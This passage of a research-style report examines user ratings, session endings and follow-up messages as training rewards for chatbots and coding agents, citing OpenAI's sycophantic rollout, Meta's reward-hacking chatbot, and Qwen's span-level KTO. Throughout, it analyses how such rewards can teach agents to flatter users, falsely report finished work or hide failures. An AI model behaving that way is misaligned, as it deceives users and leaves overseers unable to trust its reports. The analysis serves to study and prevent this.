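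Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

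OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

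OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with the same update without the thumbs reward, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

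Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### What Love reactions did to a chatbot

Meta's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of user reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight on predicted Love reactions. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

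| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically solid, but it amounts to only about 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to nearly 19%. Helpfulness scores, which come from a reward model trained on experts' comparisons, fell as the weight on Love reactions rose. Unsafe replies to the safety test prompts rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both versions trained on Love reactions.

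The model's tone became more cheerful, but its replies hardly changed in length. It also began to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't ending. Users often add a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one in the training data. In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish and the most heavily trained version kept wishing them a good day. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest counting Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is also high.

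The two versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This could matter for completion reports, because a model that candidly reports partial work often leaves the conversation open, for instance by asking whether to convert the last 6 files. A model trained to end conversations might drop that question. But nobody tested this on coding work, and none of the metrics Han and colleagues list for the three versions measures factual accuracy.

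Han and colleagues also recommend using the reward model as a check before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that A/B tests later measured. They warn against relying on it alone, because it mainly captures positive tone. The high correlation shows that the reward model predicts Love reactions well, but not that it predicts whether users got correct answers.

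### High ratings for false beliefs

Users can be pleased with a conversation that has misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It classified them by their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline.

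The comparison most relevant to coding tools covers a smaller group of conversations, those with signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements in a way that wasn't true to their own values. Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings by noting that users often expressed regret in those conversations, whereas people who hold a false belief may not know it is false. Likewise, a user who believes a coding tool's false report that a task is complete may not know the report is false when rating it.

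This evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that the misleading replies caused the high ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more accurate reply. People who come to a chatbot to have a theory confirmed may also rate more generously in general. The pattern held across subject areas, so subject area alone doesn't explain it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to pick the highest-scoring of 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially. Unlike raw user ratings, which suggest a strong preference for disempowering replies, this reward model didn't strongly favour them, but it did little to screen them out.

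### From chat to code

Ratings may favour pleasing falsehoods less in coding than in chat. Many of the Love reactions came from companionship and personal writing, and the largest gains in Meta's A/B test were in role-play and relationship support. Programmers can also check an agent's claims by running the code, while users have no similar way to check a chatbot that confirms their suspicions about a colleague.

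But the check helps only if it happens before the rating. With stars directly below the completion report, many developers will rate the work before checking it. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. Such an answer can also pass a quick test run.

Someone who checks the evidence can react differently. *AgentLens* (2026) includes a judge's 32 reviews of how pleasant a coding agent was to work with. In half of them, the judge reported inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported claims about the state of the work, such as that tests had passed when the tool output showed failures. This was the most common reason for finding the agent unpleasant. The judge assessed the agent's whole run, though, while ordinary users may never open the tool output.

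Ratings of coding agents also differ from benchmark results. In the OpenHands study, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks don't measure everything users care about. That is reasonable, since benchmarks are mostly designed for agents working alone. Users may have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 because it collaborated better, wrote more convincing messages, or both.

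For code itself, a company can train a model without ratings. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system that Tencent trained on the code its developers finally wrote. When the system makes a suggestion, it stores the text before and after the cursor. Once the developer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system collects the code that is now between the two parts. A language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the completion model learns to produce it. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

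Training on programmers' fixes to a model's code gives the model corrected examples to learn from, which a thumbs-down can't provide. This works because programmers fix bad code as part of their job. They have no such reason to rewrite an agent's completion report, so the same method would leave a false "all tests pass" uncorrected.

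## Session endings, retries and abandonment as signs of success or failure

Users rate few sessions, but every session ends, so endings give a builder some signal about all of them. *The Verification Horizon* includes such behaviour in the user feedback that can serve as a reward. It is hard to interpret, because people stop, retry and come back for many reasons and usually don't say why.

The builder has to decide where a session began and ended, find later sessions on the same job, and establish who or what stopped the session before counting its ending for or against an agent. The builder can then estimate the probability that the agent finished the job.

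### One job, several sessions

Most studies call a whole conversation a session, but *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) calls each run of an agent a session and groups the runs into tasks, which usually concern a single pull request. It collected public records of GitHub's cloud agents, which work on a remote machine and deliver their changes as pull requests.

The 363,624 tasks in AgentLogs contain 635,886 sessions, so about 43% of sessions followed an earlier one on the same task. A builder who scored each session separately could count many of the earlier ones as finished jobs. But a second session doesn't show that the first one failed. In an example from Richards and colleagues, the agent first deals with a reviewer's comment, and a developer then asks it to resolve the resulting merge conflicts, which are clashes with other changes to the same code.

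For a conversation, the builder also has to decide how long the user must be silent before the session counts as over. The clock should start when the agent sends its final message, because users are often silent while it works. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code's median turn took about 20 seconds, but one turn in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. Even with the clock started correctly, a 30-minute limit would record a silent ending when a user goes to lunch and comes back to report a crash.

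The next step is to link sessions that belong to the same job. The best evidence is an explicit identifier, such as a pull request number. Without one, the builder has to rely on clues such as a shared branch, shared files or a repeated error message.

*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that links a verified fix to the earlier moment when an agent looked up advice. The system gives a link a confidence of 1 if the record identifies the earlier event, 0.75 if the system finds a compatible recent event instead, and 0 otherwise. This confidence determines how much the outcome counts in learning. Iscan set these values by hand, so a builder who borrows the idea should check how often the links are right.

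A later session on the same project is weak evidence about the earlier one. Tang and colleagues found that developers who objected in one session objected again in the next session on that project 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without objections. Some problems probably carried over between sessions, but difficult projects and demanding developers would produce the same pattern. Since a third of sessions without objections were also followed by one with objections, a builder who blamed every later problem on the previous session would often be wrong.

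### Who or what stopped it

A session can end because the user closed the window, the connection failed, the agent took too long, or the user reached their plan's usage limit. These may look the same in a log that records only the time of the last message, so the software should also record why the session ended.

Cursor already makes a similar distinction for failed tool calls. Heule and Katz list separate categories for calls that the user aborted, calls that timed out and calls that failed because an outside provider had an outage. These categories describe single steps within a session, but a builder could classify whole sessions the same way.

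A builder can safely discard sessions cut off by a provider's outage, because the outage has nothing to do with the agent's work. Discarding sessions that end in a timeout or hit a usage limit is riskier, because an agent can cause both by working slowly or going in circles. If these endings carry no penalty, the agent can learn to run out of time on jobs it would otherwise fail, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls when Cursor discarded those examples. The builder can instead keep these sessions, label the outcome unknown, and audit some of them to find out how often the agent had made useful progress.

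### Events with more than one meaning

Once the builder knows that the user acted deliberately, the action can still have several explanations.

| Event | When the work went well | When it went badly | When it says little about the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent ending | The user has what they wanted | The user gave up, or hasn't noticed a failure | The user had to leave |
| Retry of the same request | The user wants a second version to compare | The first answer was wrong | The connection failed |
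| Rephrased request | The user refines a useful result | The agent misread the request | The first request was unclear |
| Interruption | The user has seen enough | The agent was going wrong | The user remembered a missing detail |
| Undo | The user was trying out an idea | The code was bad | The user's plans changed |
| Switch of model | A cheaper model can do the next step | The user lost patience | The user reached a usage limit |
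| Return the next day | The user builds on finished work | Yesterday's work broke | The user has an unrelated job |
| Long continuation | The user keeps assigning new work | The user keeps asking for repairs | The job is large |

The timing of an event can help explain it. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interrupted turns in real coding sessions ended just as the agent left its planning mode, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions. Users who interrupt there are probably correcting a plan before the agent changes any code. A reward that treated these interruptions as failures would discourage the agent from showing its plans.

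Other interruptions do signal failure. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions that a language model had rated lowest. One of the two most common problems was that the user stopped the agent and ended the session before it had produced anything useful.

Users can object to an agent's work by undoing it, without ever complaining in the conversation. Tang and colleagues found that developers were most likely to take over from an agent when it had done more than they asked. They suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than explaining what to remove. In such cases the code may work well, so the undo shows only that the user didn't want it.

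Switching models also makes it harder to decide which model should get the reward. The new model has to continue another model's conversation, and Heule and Katz report that its first turn is slower and more expensive because it can't reuse stored computation. If the user leaves soon afterwards, the cause may be the first model's mistakes or the delay. The simplest solution is to end one attempt and start another at the switch, and to judge each model on the state in which it left the work.

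Session length is especially risky as a reward. Suppose one agent builds three features in three turns, while another takes three turns to get a single feature working. Counting only turns would reward both equally, but reading the user's replies, as Heule and Katz do, can tell them apart. A false claim of success could even lengthen the session, because the user has to come back to report the failures it hid.

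### When silence becomes more common

In this invented example, 60% of sessions succeed, 25% fail and the user notices, and 15% fail without the user noticing. Users leave silently after 70% of successes and 20% of noticed failures. The rate for unnoticed failures is also 70%, because a user who hasn't noticed a failure behaves as if the agent had succeeded.

A new version finishes no more jobs than before, but it writes more upbeat reports, so users miss half of the failures they used to notice.

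| Outcome | Sessions, before | Silent endings, before | Sessions, after | Silent endings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 42% | 60% | 42% |
| Noticed failure | 25% | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Unnoticed failure | 15% | 10.5% | 27.5% | 19.25% |
| Total | 100% | 57.5% | 100% | 63.75% |

All the percentages are shares of all sessions. Before the change, 73% of silent endings (42 / 57.5) were successes. Afterwards, silent endings were more common, but only 66% of them were successes. A company that counted every silent ending as a success would conclude that the new version was better.

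If the reward is 1 for a silent ending and 0 otherwise, hiding a failure raises the average reward for that session from 0.2 to 0.7. Candour can lose even when users check carefully. With a noticing rate of *d*, an overclaim ends silently with probability

0.7 − 0.5*d*.

Suppose most users respond to a candid partial report by telling the agent to carry on, and only 20% leave silently. The overclaim then earns more at any noticing rate (*d*) below 100%. If 40% leave silently after a candid report, the candid report earns more once *d* exceeds 60%. This reward penalises a candid report for prompting the user to ask for the rest of the work.

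Scoring each ending by its probability of success weakens the incentive to hide failures. In the original figures, 73% of silent endings and 42% of other endings are successes, so the builder could score them 0.73 and 0.42. Hiding a failure then raises the average reward by about 0.15 instead of 0.5. The incentive is still there, though, and when the upbeat version arrives, the estimated success rate rises from 60% to 61.9% while the real rate stays the same. The builder would have to re-estimate the probabilities for the new version to see that nothing had improved.

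Later sessions can sharpen the estimate. Suppose users come back within a week and report an error in the same work after 2% of silent successes and 30% of silent failures. When a user does so, the probability that the session succeeded falls from 73% to

(0.73 × 0.02) / (0.73 × 0.02 + 0.27 × 0.30) ≈ 15%.

If the builder is only 75% sure that the error concerns the same job, the estimate should fall less. Assuming that an unrelated error would leave the estimate at 73%, the new estimate is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 73%, or about 30%.

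When no user comes back with an error within the week, the estimated probability of success rises from 73% to 79%. That estimate is right for the group as a whole, but it is also assigned to every failure that stayed hidden all week. Waiting longer therefore lowers the reward for overclaims that users discover and slightly raises it for those they don't.

### Good abandonment in web search

Search companies faced the same problem when a user typed a query and clicked on nothing. They usually treated this as a sign of dissatisfaction. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) pointed out that some of these users had found what they needed on the results page, and called this good abandonment.

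Three Google researchers counted a query as abandoned if the user clicked nothing and made no further query for 24 hours. They drew 3,600 examples from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, covering phones and computers in the United States, China and Japan. For each one, they asked whether an ideal results page could have satisfied the user without a click. Such a page could answer a currency conversion, for example, but not a query about preparing for a job interview.

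| Country | Possible good abandonment, phones | Possible good abandonment, computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, because they include doubtful cases and assume an ideal page. Li and colleagues then checked the results pages Google actually returned, which clearly or possibly answered an average of 70% of the promising phone queries and 56% of the promising computer queries. They didn't ask the users whether they were satisfied, so the study shows only how many could have been.

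A coding tool can use the same two steps. The builder first asks whether the user could have got everything they wanted from the agent's message. Silence after a question about what a function does is a fairly good sign, because the explanation may be all the user needed. Requests to understand existing code or behaviour are common, making up 18.2% of prompts in Baumann and colleagues' data. Silence after a request to convert 40 files is weaker evidence of success, because the user can't tell from the agent's message whether the conversion worked.

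The second step is to check whether the answer was there. Li and colleagues could do this by reading the results page, but somebody has to inspect the 40 files.

Later search research looked for better evidence of satisfaction than clicks. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016) note that measures based on clicks and time spent on a page miss users who are satisfied without clicking, which is known as good abandonment. They added signals such as reading time and touch gestures, and their models identified good abandonment with 75% accuracy, better than using the query and session alone.

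A code editor can record comparable behaviour, such as whether the user opened the changed files or ran the program after reading the completion report. A user's silence is better evidence of success if they ran the tests than if they closed the window after two seconds, but no search study has measured how much better.

### Customers who leave without asking for more

Intercom, which sells a customer-service AI agent called Fin, counts a customer's silence as success. It charges businesses for each conversation Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution".

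Even a confirmation can be weak evidence that the problem was solved. A reply such as "ok thanks" can count as one, and Fin then closes the conversation as resolved, according to a member of Intercom's support staff in *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*. Some customers will write this out of politeness, or before they have tried the answer. A programmer who thanks an agent that has falsely reported finishing a task would produce the same record.

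Work can also still count as a success after a person has repaired it. According to an older version of Intercom's help page, a conversation still counted as resolved if a staff member joined it later, as long as Fin had answered and the customer hadn't asked for more help. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest objected that staff would hardly contact a customer in the same chat except to solve the problem. Intercom replied that it had described the rule wrongly at an event, and that the rule depended on whether the customer had asked for help. The equivalent for a coding agent would be keeping its reward after a colleague fixes its code without reporting the problem.

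Intercom does correct for some late failures. It withdraws a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period, according to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). The forum user who posted it wanted to know about customers who return through another channel. Another user had asked Intercom for a measure of repeat contacts, arguing in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) that a customer's leaving does not reliably show success. Intercom's forum now marks that request as released. A coding company has the same difficulty tracking failures when a user takes a failed job to a rival's agent or starts a fresh chat.

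Fin can also ask a customer who has gone quiet whether they still need help. This replaces some silences with answers, but users who believed a coding agent's exaggerated claims about its work would answer "no" to the same question. The rules concern billing and don't show that Intercom trains Fin on resolutions. But a business that picks its agent by resolution rate counts silence in the agent's favor.

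### Records of real coding sessions

Several research groups have collected sessions from developers at work, though each collection leaves out something that matters for judging endings.

| Collection | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues) | Almost 18,000 conversations | Sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 conversations | Complaints that developers never wrote down |
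| AgentLogs (Richards and colleagues) | 363,624 tasks | Private projects, and almost all agents except Copilot's |
| TraceLab | 4,265 conversations | Prompts and the agents' output |
| Microsoft's study of Copilot | 13.5 million conversations | Everything except overall statistics |

The descriptions of TraceLab and Microsoft's study come from Richards and colleagues. The first two collections overlap because Tang and colleagues included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat.

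SWE-chat collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool, which saves a session only when they commit work from it. Baumann and colleagues therefore expect the data to overstate success. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The share of sessions that developers abandoned without a commit is unknown. If it were 10%, and each of those sessions deserved a score of 0, the average across all sessions would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

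AgentLogs avoids this problem because GitHub displays cloud-agent sessions on public projects whether or not they succeed. It also records what started almost every session. A failed automated check triggered 1.9% of them, so a builder who counted every new session as a returning user would be wrong about those. Changes in record-keeping can also mislead. Over two weeks in late 2025, nearly two-thirds of the recorded sessions were requests for code review, which are rare in the data at other times. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent sessions.

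Comparisons between agents need similar care. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code session had five user messages, while the median session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had one. At least half of the Codex sessions therefore ended without the user replying to the agent's work. Codex users may have been happier, or they may have given it self-contained jobs.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something. In most of the others, the developer may have fixed the code outside the chat, accepted the fault or given up. Where a resolution was visible, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained in 91.49% of cases and corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99%.

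### Labels, surveys and later commits

People agree much more easily on what a user did than on whether the session succeeded. In Baumann and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the user was pushing back. When they scored 90 sessions for success, their agreement was only 0.503 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. The language model that scored the full collection reached 0.60 against the researchers' final scores.

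That model is also instructed to give heavy weight to how a session ended, lowering the score if the user silently leaves after an unresolved error and treating a satisfied sign-off as a good sign. This is reasonable for finding troubled sessions, but it makes the scores unsuitable for testing whether endings predict success. If the assistant overstates what it did and the user leaves satisfied, the score could rise unless the model detects the problem in the code or test results.

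Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues surveyed the developers whose sessions they labelled. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions with later commits, but they could match only 47.7% of sessions clearly enough for that analysis.

Those commits also show why code survival is an imperfect check. When agents wrote almost all of the committed code, developers kept 69.9% of the lines the agent had left in place, compared with 62.6% when developers and agents wrote the code together. Yet an automated scanner found that the mostly agent-written commits introduced about three times as many possible security flaws per line. The two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but less checking could also explain both results, because developers who check less would keep more code and miss more flaws.

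### A validation sample

A builder can test session labels with an audit and a survey of the same sessions. To establish whether the agent finished the job, the auditor should run tests or inspect the code without seeing the completion report or how the session ended, since either could influence the verdict. The survey asks users whether they think the job is finished, how they know, and why they stopped. Both methods are needed because users can't report failures they haven't discovered, and the audit doesn't show why they left.

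The builder should sample at least three groups: silent endings after the assistant claims to have finished, silent endings after it admits the work is only partly done, and all other endings. Auditing 400 randomly chosen sessions in each group gives a success rate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the builder surveys the users of those sessions instead and a quarter of them answer, each group yields 100 replies and a margin of about 10 points. Getting 400 replies per group would take 1,600 invitations, and the people who answer may still differ from those who don't.

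These margins assume independent sessions, so the builder should take only one session from each user or adjust for repeat users. Small groups need to be oversampled, then weighted back to their true share in any overall figure. Tang and colleagues needed to oversample when they checked how well their language model identified who had resolved a problem. Only 14 of their 100 sampled episodes had a visible resolution, so they expanded that group to 34. The model was right in 88% of them, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 73% to 95%.

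The builder should send the survey when the session ends and again a week later. The builder can also combine the two rounds with the audit to estimate the noticing rate.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary because it mixes two kinds of error. In the invented example, the rule that treats silence as success labels 39% of failed sessions as successes and 30% of successful sessions as failures. After the reports become more upbeat, the first error rate rises to 54% and the second stays at 30%. The builder should report both rates, separately for overclaims and candid reports, because a rule that scores one more leniently than the other will influence what the agent writes. If the labels are probabilities, the builder should also check that about 70% of the sessions labelled 0.7 succeeded.

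Each new version of the agent needs its own check. A builder would have to audit about 650 silent endings from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in their success rate from 73% to 66%.

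## Users' follow-up messages as a reward

After an agent stops, the user may reply with a complaint, thanks, an error message or the next request. To use that reply as a reward in training, developers have to turn it into a number. Cursor and the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, both use a language model, usually called a judge, to score the reply.

### From a message to a label

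*The Verification Horizon*, which the Qwen team published in June 2026, includes the full instructions for its judge. The judge reads the agent's response and the user's next message, then labels the response positive, neutral or negative. The label depends only on what the user expressed. It is negative if the user complains, even when the agent appears to be right, and neutral if the user doesn't comment on the work, even when there appears to be a serious problem. The judge must cite the user's words as evidence, and it leans towards neutral when the message is ambiguous.

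| User's next message | Qwen's label |
|---|---|
| Says it works now, and asks for something more | Positive |
| Asks to extend a data structure the agent designed | Positive, because the user is building on the agent's output |
| Asks for a new feature, without mentioning the last one | Neutral |
| Says "okay" and starts a different task | Neutral |
| Asks whether the agent forgot something | Negative, because the question is rhetorical |
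| Pastes an error from running the agent's code | Negative |
| Pastes an error from elsewhere that the agent asked to see | Neutral |

Heule and Katz agree with the Qwen team about errors from the agent's code, but they treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, while Qwen's judge would usually rate it neutral. Cursor hasn't said whether it also trains on these signals.

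### Moving on before the fault appears

Counting the next request as success makes sense when the user can see the result. Someone who asked for a button and finds that it works will go on to the next thing. But a user who believes a false report also moves on. In the library move, a user who reads that all 40 files now use the new library may ask for a new feature straight away. The judge then records a success, although 6 files still use the old library.

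An invented example shows how much this choice of label matters. Suppose success scores +1, neutral 0 and failure −1. After an overclaim, users who notice the fault paste an error, and the rest move on. After a candid partial report, 20% of users complain and the others tell the agent to do the remaining work, which counts as neutral, so the candid report averages −0.2.

If the user moving on counts as success, the overclaim gets an average reward of 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the share of failures that users notice. The candid report then gets a higher average reward only if users notice more than 60% of the failures. If moving on counts as neutral, the overclaim's average reward is −*d*, and the threshold falls to 20%.

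The Qwen rule still rewards some work with faults the user hasn't discovered. Suppose the user replies, "Now that every file uses the new library, delete the old one." This message builds directly on the agent's claim, so the label would probably be positive, even though deleting the old library would break 6 files.

A late complaint, like a late rating, can also be assigned to the wrong work. If the user has asked for two more features before the error appears, the negative label goes to the second new feature.

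A reward based on pasted errors can also penalize an agent for disclosing failures. If the agent reports that two tests fail, the user may paste the test output to help it find the cause. Qwen's default rule counts an error from the agent's own code as negative, and the instructions make no exception for errors the agent has already disclosed. A drop in complaints, such as the 3.13% drop in Composer's A/B test, could therefore reflect fewer disclosures as well as fewer faults.

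### Half a million labelled rounds

The conversations in the Qwen study came from senior software engineers inside the company, who used a coding assistant for their daily work. The judge, a version of the team's Qwen-Plus model, labelled 535,737 rounds in 125,528 conversations. A round is one user message and the agent's complete response. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds, and 90% within eight.

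Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Developers evidently complain much more readily than they praise. The judge's confidence was high for 81.8% of negative labels but only 18.7% of neutral ones.

Each negative label has one main reason:

| Reason | Share of negative labels |
|---|---|
| Execution error (right aim, faulty work) | 56.6% |
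| Misunderstanding | 21.1% |
| Omission | 8.9% |
| Doing more than the user asked | 6.3% |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% |
| Communication | 2.1% |

The assistant may have misreported its work more often than the small share for communication suggests, because that category covers matters such as format and clarity. If a user pastes an error after the agent has claimed success, the judge records an execution error but doesn't separately record the false claim. Tang and colleagues did look for misreporting and found it in over a fifth of developers' objections.

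The judge also classed 57.8% of conversations as partial successes overall, 32.6% as full successes, 8.6% as failures and 1.0% as abandoned. "Partial success" is a loose category. One of the team's examples is a conversation where the main feature passed its tests, but the user had moved on to new requirements and the work was still in progress.

The evidence for the labels' reliability is weak. The Qwen team points out that 60.8% of rounds were labeled negative in the average failed conversation, compared with 7.6% in the average successful one. But the same judge assigned the round labels and the outcomes in a single answer, so the gap mostly shows that the judge was consistent with itself. The team reports no comparison with human labels.

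People can agree on such labels fairly well. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated chatbot conversations by hand. When two of them labelled the same conversations as positive, negative or no feedback, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model they tested, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse. In full conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Qwen's judge is a newer model with much more detailed instructions, so it probably does better, but a builder should measure this.

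The most useful field for overclaims records whether the user's verdict was fair. The instructions describe a user who glances at a function and says it looks fine, although the function would call itself forever. The judge should label this feedback positive but unfair, and the Qwen team warns against using such cases as positive examples. The team says builders can filter or downweight unfair complaints, but its description of the training doesn't mention a filter for unfair praise.

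The judge is also limited in how well it can detect undeserved praise. Before labelling, the team removed the agent's reasoning and long tool outputs, leaving its text and a summary of its tool calls. Without the test output, the judge may accept a false claim that "all tests pass", as the user did. It rated 98.9% of users' verdicts as reasonable, which could mean either that these engineers were rarely misled or that the judge missed the same false claims they did.

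### Span-level KTO

The team's baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trained models to imitate every response in these conversations, whatever its label. The most successful of the several methods they tried adapted KTO, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad, to work on spans. A span is the agent's response to one user request, and its label comes from the user's next message.

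For a span *S*, the method computes an implicit reward:

*r*(*S*) = Σ [log π(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here *y* is a token in the span and *x* is everything before it. The model being trained gives that token probability π, and a frozen copy from before training gives it probability π₀. The sum runs over every token in the span, so *r*(*S*) is positive if training has made the response more likely.

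The training program compares this reward with a reference point, *z*, which is a running average over recent spans. After each batch of data, it replaces *z* with α*z* + (1 − α)*m*, where *m* is the batch's average reward and α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly *z* moves. Let *A* = *r*(*S*) − *z*. The loss, which training tries to make smaller, is then

−λ₊σ(β*A*) for a positive span,

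−λ₋σ(−β*A*) for a negative span.

The function σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how sharply the loss responds to *A*, while λ₊ and λ₋ set the weight of positive and negative spans. Neutral spans have a separate term:

total loss = average span loss − average of log π(*y* | *x*) over neutral tokens.

Suppose a user points out a false claim in a response of 2,000 tokens. With β at 0.01, λ₋ at 1 and *z* at 0, *A* reaches 100 if the model makes each token about 5% more likely than the frozen copy does. The loss is then −σ(−1), or −0.27. Lowering *A* to −100 would reduce the loss to −0.73, so training makes the response less likely. The loss gives every token in the span equal weight, so any good code in the response becomes less likely along with the false claim. The model can learn which part was at fault only from differences across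 many spans.

The neutral term matters more for overclaims that nobody notices. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to reproduce a neutral response, so a neutral label is not the same as a reward of 0. If a user believes a false report and moves on, the report is labeled neutral and the model learns to imitate it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations would have the same problem, but span-level KTO corrects only the overclaims that users object to.

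No user message follows the last response in each conversation, so it can't be judged this way. These 125,528 responses are almost a quarter of the total, and many presumably report that the job is complete. The Qwen team doesn't explain how it treated them.

### What the training changed

Span-level KTO did better than plain imitation on all five benchmarks the team used. These include SWE-bench Verified, in which agents must fix problems in real open-source projects, and Aone-bench, an internal software engineering test.

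| Benchmark | Imitation | Span-level KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following a harness's instructions) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, the gain was 7.8 percentage points. The team compared the best saved version from each method, which probably inflates all the scores a little, but that can't explain a gain as large as the one on Aone-bench.

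A model can pass a benchmark's tests without fixing the problem. In a separate experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, a model trained on test results passed 41.35% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in runs that a monitor flagged for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. The paper's results for user feedback don't separate out such passes.

Simpler uses of the labels helped less. The team tried training the model to imitate responses, with a weight of 1.2 for positive tokens, 1 for neutral ones and various values for negative ones. The table gives the average score on three versions of SWE-bench.

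| Weight on negative responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (plain imitation) | 41.8% |

Removing the negative responses made the model worse, and so did halving their weight. Discarding whole conversations that ended in failure or abandonment didn't significantly improve it. The team concludes that a response the user rejected can still contain useful work. For example, an agent may have read the right files and made nine good edits before the tenth broke something.

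Discarding failures would also do little about overclaims, because it removes a conversation only if the user found the fault.

Complaints proved useful once training could steer the model away from the responses that drew them. Negative labels outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one, and KTO's inventors normally recommend giving the more common label less weight to compensate. The Qwen team tried weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for the negative labels (λ₋) and got the best results at 1. This suits a builder who wants training to penalize overclaims heavily when users catch them.

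### Whether the rubric scored honesty

The Qwen team also had an AI judge score its models' behavior on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six categories. On tasks the models solved, span-level KTO improved the scores by 0.5% to 6.8%. On unsolved tasks, it raised the communication score by 26.5%, the efficiency score by 34.5% and the score for execution errors by 13.9%. The team takes this to mean that the model behaves more professionally when it can't finish the job.

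Only one of the communication score's seven items, "status transparency", covers whether the agent states what is done, what isn't and what risks remain. The others include conciseness, format and whether the user can copy and run the commands. The score's 26.5% gain could therefore have come with no change in transparency. For example, if the score is the average of its items and all seven started at 2, the other six would need to rise to about 2.6.

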